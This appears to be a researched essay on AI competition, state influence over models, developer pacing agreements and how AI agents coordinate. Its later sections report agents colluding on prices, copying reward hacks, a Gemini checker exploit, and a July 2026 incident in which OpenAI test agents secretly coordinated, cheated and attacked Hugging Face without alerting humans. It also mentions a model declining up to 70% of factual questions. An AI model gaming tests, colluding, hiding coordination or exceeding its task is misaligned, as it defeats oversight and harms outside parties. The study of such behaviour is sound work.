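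OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the deadline. The company accepted use for all lawful purposes but said the agreement also contained limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Some users uninstalled ChatGPT in protest.

Although the department had a replacement, Hegseth went further on March 3 and declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for companies from adversary countries. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. According to Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*, the department wanted to stop all military suppliers from contracting with the company, so Anthropic could have lost many customers outside government.

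The designation rested on two separate laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 26 | A federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocks one designation |
| August | A judge again rules for Anthropic |
| September 25 | An appeals court in Washington upholds the other designation by two votes to one |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the appeals court to reconsider |

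Lin accepted that the government could choose not to use Anthropic's products. But the government seemed to be punishing the company for publicly criticising the administration, which would violate the constitutional right to free speech, the German broadcaster DW reported. The majority in Washington held that the department had "ample support" for its view that Claude in its systems posed a security risk. Anthropic replied that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

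Competition helped both sides. It gave the department another supplier, so Anthropic's refusal did much less harm to the military. It also meant that Anthropic, with its large share of business customers, could afford to refuse. A small developer that depended on defence contracts would probably have given in.

Critics of the department's demand could also point to Anthropic, which had refused it. But Anthropic's refusal could not by itself keep AI out of mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, because one supplier's limits protect the public only if the other suppliers insist on them too.

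### Text that every developer shares

Governments can also influence AI systems that they neither regulate nor pay for, by publishing large amounts of free text that developers use for training. Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this process in China in *State media control influences large language models* (2026). They searched CulturaX, an open dataset of web text, for long passages shared with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected.

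About 1.6% of the Chinese-language documents matched, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. A developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the matching text, because other websites had copied it.

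Waight and colleagues then further trained an older open-weight model from Meta on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Training on ordinary Chinese web text shifted the answers in the same direction, but less.

Researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they compared the models' answers in different languages. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5's answers to the same question, one prompted in Chinese and one in English, without knowing which was which. In 75% of pairs, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%, as expected by chance. Claude models showed the same tendency when another model judged the answers.

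The pattern extends beyond China. Among 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language, models gave more favourable answers about the governments of countries with less press freedom when asked in the local language than in English. This is a correlation, and people who write in a country's language may praise its government for reasons other than propaganda. The training experiment makes the propaganda explanation more plausible, though it used a small model and may not reproduce how companies train large ones.

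Solomon Messing, who co-wrote the study, repeated the tests on newer models and found that every current model he tried was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Of the nine models he ranked, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the answers most favourable to China in both languages. Switching from OpenAI's model to Anthropic's would therefore do little for a Chinese speaker, since both show the tendency, and switching to DeepSeek's would bring answers even more favourable to China.

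Independent publishers may be adding to the imbalance by protecting their own work. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared state-funded news outlets under government control with editorially independent ones, such as the BBC, in a large collection of English web pages that developers use for training. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Much of the recent increase occurred because independent outlets began blocking automated programs from collecting their pages, while most controlled outlets still allowed it.

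The 93% figure needs context, because state media made up only about 0.2% of English pages in 2025. The study also applied 2025 labels to every year, and with the 2022 labels the rise is from 33% to 82%. The problem is more serious in languages with little text online. State media supplied 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages, and more than half of those pages came from controlled outlets.

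Many assistants also look up web pages before they answer. Li and colleagues gave four older models state-media articles to consult on 251 disputed territories. When a model had only one country's articles, its answers tended to move towards that country's claims. When it had articles from all the rival claimants, its answers became more consistent across languages but agreed less often with Wikipedia, the researchers' standard of accuracy.

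### The Pravda network

Russian propagandists appear to be targeting AI systems deliberately. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators, published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) tested ten leading chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, and reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. According to DW, the test used 15 false claims and three versions of each question, one of which imitated someone trying to produce propaganda.

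*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in a Harvard journal on misinformation, found a much smaller effect. It asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions several times each, in Britain and Switzerland. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim. About 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on the claim, and only four answers cited one in support of a false claim. The study criticises NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

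Almost all the citations, including those four, were in answers to questions about obscure details that only Pravda sites had covered. The study therefore attributes them to "data voids", subjects on which a search finds few reliable pages, rather than to successful manipulation. The distinction may matter less than it seems, because a network that invents a detailed story creates a subject on which it is the only source. Still, someone who asks ordinary questions about the war in Ukraine is unlikely to get these claims.

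Competing chatbots differed in how often they supported false claims. In Switzerland, Gemini did so in 13.5% of its answers, while Copilot and Grok did so in 3.8% of theirs. But several chatbots gave false answers to the same questions, so a user who checked a false answer with a second chatbot could get another false answer.

Later tests used other Russian sources. The British think tank Demos asked models from five companies about 50 claims from a fake human rights group that the EU and the United States have sanctioned. One claim was that Ukraine puts soldiers' bodies in meat products. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that all five models cited the group favourably at least once. About 17% of answers treated its claims as legitimate or endorsed them, while 52% rejected or debunked them. OpenAI objected that Demos had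 used a retired model that was never the public version of ChatGPT.

A company can stop its assistant from consulting a propaganda website as soon as it learns of the problem, but propaganda in training data is harder to remove because the company may have to retrain the model. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. It found 37 English-language Pravda pages there in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Those pages were still a tiny fraction of the archive, and developers filter what they take from it. An older Meta model could complete one Russian state-media article almost word for word, but showed no trace of another Russian campaign with nearly 10,000 archived pages.

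Competition has some value here because developers can differ in how carefully they filter training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, describes a model whose developers removed Russian state propaganda from its training data. But if most developers use the same archive with weak filters, another competitor adds little protection.

### When rivals protected users

| Case | Who applied pressure | How it came to light | What rivals changed |
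|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | The owner | Users' posts and a newspaper's test | Users could compare answers and leave |
| Chinese models | The state, through binding rules | Published rules and researchers' tests | Little, because the rules bind them all |
| "Woke AI" order | The state, as a customer | A public order | Agencies could choose another supplier |
| Anthropic | The state, as a customer and through security law | Public statements and court cases | The military had a replacement, and Anthropic had other customers |
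| Propaganda | Governments, through text on the web | Studies of training data and answers | Little, where developers used the same text |

Whether competition helped depended largely on how many suppliers had to cooperate. In the bribery model, a politician who wants to hide a scandal must pay every outlet. Musk similarly could not control what other companies' assistants said about him. The Pentagon wanted a service, so it needed only one willing supplier. Competition therefore makes it harder to suppress information but easier to find a supplier for a controversial job.

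With one dominant AI system, the Grok changes would have reached nearly everyone, and users would have had no comparable assistant to check its answers against. The Pentagon would have had no ready replacement if the dominant developer had refused its terms. It might have accepted the developer's limits, but it would have had a much stronger reason to force compliance or take control of the company.

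## Game models and the record: can rival developers agree on limits?

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the deadline. Similarly, if one developer slows down to make its models safer, its rivals may not. Safety testing takes staff, computing power and time, so a developer that skips some of it can release a stronger model sooner. If the reward goes to whoever is first while everyone shares the risk, all the developers may cut back on safety even though each would prefer that nobody did.

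### How a race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this worry into a small mathematical model in which n teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest c − s wins, so more precautions make a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

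A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. The range of capabilities, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team that drops all its precautions gains one point, which is half that range when µ is 2 but a tenth when µ is 10.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Beating a rival is worth se more to the team than losing to it, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases the cut only adds risk, at an expected cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

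s = µ/(en)

If this is more than 1, teams choose complete safety. With five teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. Because all five reduce safety equally, each still has a one-in-five chance of winning, and the extra risk gives none of them an advantage.

If all five teams agreed on complete safety, each team's expected payoff would rise from 0.08 to 0.20. But a team that then secretly cut safety by a small amount ε would gain 0.5ε and lose only 0.2ε. An agreement that nobody can check would therefore probably fail.

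The table gives the chance of disaster when e is 1.

| What each team knows | µ = 2, two teams | µ = 2, five teams | µ = 10, two teams | µ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and adding teams makes it less likely that a weak one wins.

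Knowing more about rivals can also be dangerous. When all capabilities are public, the leading team cuts safety if the second team is close behind, and the gap is usually smaller when there are more teams. Friendlier relations reduce the risk in every case. With five teams that know nothing about capabilities and µ = 2, halving the enmity between teams lowers the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

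The model assumes a single race with one winner, whereas real developers release new AI systems every few months and can learn from each other's accidents. It also leaves out customers, courts and regulators, any of which could punish a careless team before it won.

### Forty-three simulated races

People playing a game can negotiate, cheat and change their minds, which the teams in the model can't do. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising held between 2020 and 2024. In this role-playing game, players lead AI companies and governments as AI becomes more powerful. The facilitators found that races tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Companies' interests also clashed with those of their governments.

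These are the facilitators' impressions of many different sessions, and nobody played the same game with one developer and then with five to compare the results. The game's designers also decided how dangerous AI would be, so the lesson that racing is risky is partly built into the rules. The charity that now runs the game exists partly to raise awareness of AI's risks, and money seems a smaller source of bias than that mission, since roughly half the sessions were unpaid and facilitators often gave up their fee for the rest. The players had no real companies or countries to lose, which could make them either more reckless or more willing to compromise than actual leaders.

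### The case for keeping rivals

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that when people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Companies can also copy safety methods that a rival publishes.

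Amodei calls these effects very strong, but his evidence is his own experience, and the argument justifies his company's existence. He accepts that commercial pressure also drives a race to the bottom. He adds that the race to the top works best for the company in the lead, yet staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

Rivals can also find faults that a company misses or would rather not publicise. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Anthropic found some of OpenAI's models more willing than its own to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy.

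Competition probably rewards safety best where customers can see it. A business will notice if an AI agent deletes its files, and can buy from someone else. But it can't see whether a developer rushed the tests on an AI system still in training, which is when the danger arises in the race model.

Regulation could cover what customers can't see, and the companies wouldn't have to merge. Banks compete while government supervisors work inside some of them, and Amodei cites this as a precedent for AI. If every developer has to meet the same standard, a careful one loses nothing to its rivals by meeting it.

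### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic's original safety policy, published in 2023, committed it to pausing development if its models became too capable for its safeguards. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The race model predicts this choice for a team that expects its rivals to continue. The decision is also evidence against a race to the top, since the company that most wanted to set an example gave up one of the most demanding commitments in the industry.

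By September, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the platform Hugging Face during a test. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, similar to an employee's.
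2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. Constantin (2026) reported on September 12, in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match it. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Elon Musk also responded favourably. The race to the top worked quickly in this case, but the measure doesn't require anyone to slow down.

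OpenAI did slow down alone, at least briefly. In September, after an agent had escaped from a closed test environment, the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, a pause that it says came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). A team in the race model would not have done this. But the pause followed an alarming failure, and OpenAI now cites the competitive disadvantage to argue for shared rules that would keep cautious developers from falling behind.

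On September 29, President Trump and six firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names the firms as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and says the White House was considering binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as telling companies to press ahead and "police yourselves". The accord shows that rivals can agree on procedures, which are much easier to accept than a limit on capability.

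### Safety agreement or cartel?

Agreements between competitors can be illegal in the United States even when their purpose is good. On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, the main American law against such agreements. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, and they want triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement.

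In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) explains that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk.

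The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, but their case gives companies a reason to say less in public about safety cooperation. That would make any agreement harder for outsiders to judge.

Some politicians and lawyers had already tried to reduce the legal risk. In August, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supported a bill to protect legitimate joint work on AI security. Senators also tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Sharing a warning about a security flaw is easier to defend than agreeing to delay better products, because a delay restricts what the companies compete on.

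Officials were suspicious when AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks.

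These suspicions have some basis. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei proposed to slow it. A limit on progress protects whoever is ahead, and could turn a temporary lead into lasting dominance even if everyone who agreed to it was sincere.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), in which antitrust experts answer whether such cooperation needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the authorities. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries have a long history of restricting competition in the name of safety. Another preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown that their own incentives don't make AI safe.

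Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have several legal routes to joint safety work. Antitrust law therefore seems a smaller obstacle to sharing safety research than to agreeing on a speed limit. A limit imposed by law would avoid much of the difficulty, since companies can obey a regulation without making an agreement with each other.

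### What would a limit measure?

An agreed limit needs a number that every company can measure the same way. In late November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text it has not seen, with lower scores being better. If a model always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Researchers usually track the logarithm of perplexity, which they call pretraining loss because it measures the first stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text.

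Pachocki published OpenAI's scores to start the process. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed them for the independent evaluator METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI would have taken about four and a half years to reach a limit 0.1 below its current loss at the old rate, but would take less than eight months at the new one.

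On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers could raise the limits as safety methods improve, but would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also praise competition for giving people choice and preventing a concentration of power, so they want competing developers to share the same limits. But Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. In the race model, each team gains by cheating if nobody is checking, which suggests that an agreement would depend on these details.

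Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to relying on loss alone because it doesn't measure the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results.

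*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes Kaplan's examples, which come from OpenAI's older models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's measure of general capability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker GPT-4.5 before o3.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on the first stage would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Similarly, Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that developers could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

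Developers could also cheat on a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to text that contains a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily spot this trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also expect companies to accumulate better training methods while the limit holds, and then to advance very fast if it is lifted or somebody breaks it. They still support the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because even an imperfect limit would gain time and could be improved.

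Developers can't check each other's compliance without learning how close their rivals are, and the race model treats that knowledge as dangerous. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the scores shows competitors where OpenAI stands. Reporting only to an independent evaluator could reduce this problem. By early December, the two leading developers had exchanged data and criticism in public but had not agreed on a limit.

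### What a single developer would solve

A single American developer would have no domestic rival, so it could pause for a month without losing customers to a competitor. It would not need an antitrust waiver or a measure that several companies accept. In the race model, a lone team always chooses complete safety because it has nobody to beat. But the model also assumes that complete precautions prevent every disaster and that the team knows what they are, whereas a real developer with no rivals could still get its precautions wrong.

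A single American developer would still have foreign rivals. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that reason would also apply if Anthropic were the only American developer. In the race model, greater hostility can cancel nearly all the benefit of having fewer teams. When all capabilities are public and µ is 2, five companies with an enmity of 0.5 have a 45% chance of disaster, and two national projects with an enmity of 1 have a 42% chance. Some people nevertheless propose merging developers into one project to improve a country's position against China. States would need agreements with each other whether there were one developer or many, and so far those agreements are modest. Amodei credits the White House with steps towards a hotline on which the United States and China could report AI incidents to each other.

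A lone developer would also be harder for outsiders to judge. Kaplan could challenge OpenAI's proposed measure within days because Anthropic trains similar models and has its own data. Evaluators inside a single developer could still inspect its methods, but they couldn't compare its results with another company's and might depend on the developer for access. Employees who disagreed with its safety decisions would have no comparable company to join, and job candidates would have no rival offer to use as pressure.

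## Experiments and incidents: how groups of AI agents coordinate

AI agents can start acting together within hours, sometimes without exchanging a message, whereas rival developers can negotiate for months without agreeing on a limit. Anthropic, which studies groups of its own agents, thinks agents may come to interact with one another more than people do before anyone understands how to make those interactions go well.

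Coordination among AI agents matters for politics when the agents work for institutions that ought to check one another. Suppose a ministry uses agents to award contracts, an audit office uses agents to inspect the awards, and a newspaper uses agents to search the records. The agents may be copies of one model, different models from one owner, or models from rival owners. The evidence on coordination is strongest for copies of one model and weakest for groups that mix rival owners' models.

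### High prices without an agreement

Economists have long studied unplanned coordination between pricing programs. Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) simulated firms that set prices with Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and learns which ones bring the best results. The programs couldn't communicate and nobody told them to cooperate, yet they learned to keep prices above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the other cut too for a while, and then both went back to the high price. Firms had good reasons not to use these programs, because they needed long training and competitors could easily exploit them.

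Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told two agents built on GPT-4 to maximise long-run profit and let them set prices for 300 rounds. The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. When the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

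In their notes, some agents warned against starting a price war. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's notes with such a warning, the agent set higher prices, so the warnings probably contributed to the high prices.

The experiments also included auctions. Under one set of instructions, two bidding agents bid so low that they kept about 11.5% of the item's value as profit, whereas full competition would have left them almost nothing. Slightly different instructions led agents to bid nearly the item's full value. A government that auctions broadcasting licences could lose money if agents bid low.

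Most of these experiments used identical agents. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested models from four rival companies in a market with four firms. Profits were scored so that 0% is what firms make under competition and 100% is what they would make as a single monopoly. Four copies of Claude reached 79%, four of Gemini 72% and four of DeepSeek 24%. Four copies of GPT scored below zero because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level and drove customers away.

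| Firms in the market | Profit on this scale | Average for the same models in uniform markets |
|---|---|---|
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 76% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 48% |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 35% | 29% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 52% |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −4% | 32% |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −11% | 4% |
| One of each | 2% | 40% |

Mixed markets averaged 31% and uniform ones 40%, a difference that could be due to chance. Which models were in the market seemed to matter more than how many. Gemini opened with the same high price in every run, and each pair that included it made more than the average of what its two models made in their own uniform markets. The market with one model from each company had an average price of 1.41, close to the competitive price of 1.33. This is the best evidence here for having several owners, but none of the differences in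 the table is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Lee also used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, and stronger models might behave differently.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), whose results Lee summarises, found that pairs of models from rival companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Telling the models not to collude didn't help, but outside enforcement did. In a study of real markets, Assad and colleagues (2024) found that in German local markets with two petrol stations, profit margins rose when both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

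Competition law generally requires proof of an agreement. People who overpay because of pricing agents may have no evidence of one, since every seller may have acted in good faith. The consumers who sued AI companies over an alleged slowdown could at least cite the companies' public statements.

### How cheating spreads

Agents can also pick up behaviour that their instructions forbid. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents, with designs and predictions fixed in advance. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The rules prohibited gaming the tests and required agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible.

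When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions and whether an automatic check had accepted them. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents in these teams started cheating without a planted example. Their instructions mentioned in one sentence that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, and 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty.

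Catching cheats only partly stopped cheating from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that other agents take an accepted cheat as permission, but that even a rejected one shows them how to pass the test.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated in every round, and no label marked its work as accepted. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12% when they posted warnings.

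Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. In a smaller experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they saw one cheater's unlabelled work and no warning. One warning reduced this to 12 and two warnings to 2. But once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. An audit office's agents might therefore do much more good by objecting before a ministry approves a contract than by criticising it afterwards.

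It is less clear how long the effect lasts. All the agents in the networks followed the rules when they moved on to a second problem. In another experiment, agents that had seen a cheat accepted were given a new problem in the same conversation, and 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record.

Using several models from one company seems to offer little protection. All five OpenAI models in the study cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, though some much more than others. Two small open models, from Meta and Alibaba, did too. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. An agent like this in a mixed team might warn the others in time, but Vaid didn't test mixed teams.

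A country also cannot count on any one company's models to resist copying cheats. Vaid notes that in tests reported in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Hu and colleagues also found that agents built on small open-weight models could lead stronger closed models to cheat, so the behaviour can pass between models with different owners.

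### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity test. Each was supposed to work alone, and some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within days. They worked together on ways to cheat the test, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

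METR looked for agents that resisted the attack. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for some hours before the attack, over 90% joined. METR describes one agent that refused to take part. No agent alerted a human, and at most six considered it.

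Agents sometimes restrained one another. One proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset and invited objections, then dropped the idea when another agent objected. Both were probably part of a group that was breaking into a company's systems at the time.

About 95% of the agents in the incident were copies of an unreleased OpenAI research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. The incident is therefore evidence about how copies of one model coordinate, and how two models from the same company do, but not about models from competing companies. It also makes agents look more willing to join a bloc than they are, because the ones that found the message board usually had impossible tasks.

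A related weakness of the investigation was that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the material, because there was far too much for people to read. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and METR could not rule out that it gave misleading answers. A country with one dominant AI system might have to rely on that system to investigate itself.

Copies of one model don't always side with one another. In September the technology site tbreak reported that Davide Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind had given 100 copies of Gemini a set of unsolved mathematical problems. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs, and fake solutions spread through the remaining problems in 27 minutes. Other copies examined the fakes, messaged their peers, refused to continue and filed complaints. They couldn't stop the cheating themselves, so their complaints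 were of little use unless someone with authority received them.

### Do mixed groups behave better?

Copies of one model can coordinate without communicating because they tend to make the same choices. *More than Independent* (2026) studied this with agents that could share answers if they chose the same page titles. If a model picks title t with probability p(t), two of its copies match with probability Σp(t)². If another model picks t with probability q(t), a copy of the first model and a copy of the second match with probability Σp(t)q(t).

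Suppose one model picks the first of two possible titles 80% of the time and another model picks it 20% of the time. Two copies of the same model then choose the same title 68% of the time, compared with 32% for the two different models.

In the experiments, all 28 mixtures of small Qwen and Gemma models, made by Alibaba and Google, colluded less than expected from groups that each used only one of the models. Collusion was 2 to 8 percentage points lower than expected with two models and 9 to 16 points lower with three. But copies of the same model still colluded with each other. In a group with four copies of each of two models, Gemma's copies colluded 49.8% of the time, compared with 52.0% in a group of just four Gemma copies. Mixing had split one bloc into two smaller ones, and the agents within each were hardly more independent than before.

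Experiments in which agents debate have given different results on whether mixing models makes a team's members more independent. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that agents agreed more with agents from their own model family than with those from other families, and that a large mixed team was equivalent to a greater number of independent members than a large uniform one. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), however, agents in mixed teams adopted the most common answer about as often as agents in uniform teams. The mixed teams were also less accurate than a uniform team of their better model in six of eight comparisons. Both studies used small open models, which may give way to other agents more easily than frontier models.

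### Many agents, few independent actors

A country could have millions of AI agents but few that act independently. Suppose a regulator asks for comments on a new rule and citizens' agents send 100,000 replies. If most of the agents are copies of one model, the replies may contain only a few distinct arguments, and the regulator could mistake that model's tendencies for public opinion. Using several competing models would help less than using the same number of independent ones, because competing models already share many errors.

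Testing each agent separately won't reveal this problem. Will Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group of individually safe agents is often unsafe, and that misbehaviour may be correlated across copies. Vaid's agents mostly followed the rules until they could see one another's accepted work. Independence therefore depends on what agents can see as well as on who made them. An audit office that uses a rival company's model might still copy the ministry's mistakes if it reads the ministry's records of approved work. If both offices used copies of one model but worked separately, the audit office could still catch some of those mistakes.

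### Cheaper agreements

Coordination between agents could also be useful in politics. Towns that share a river, or thousands of small firms that depend on one platform, often fail to agree because negotiating takes too long or each hopes the others will do the work. The Hugging Face incident suggests that agents can overcome both problems. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages. The group later developed rules for assigning work, pausing shared projects and vetoing proposals. METR saw no clear attempts to leave the work to others, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

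However, these agents had nearly the same goal, unlike towns that share a river. The agents' rules also sometimes failed. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan and went ahead when it received none.

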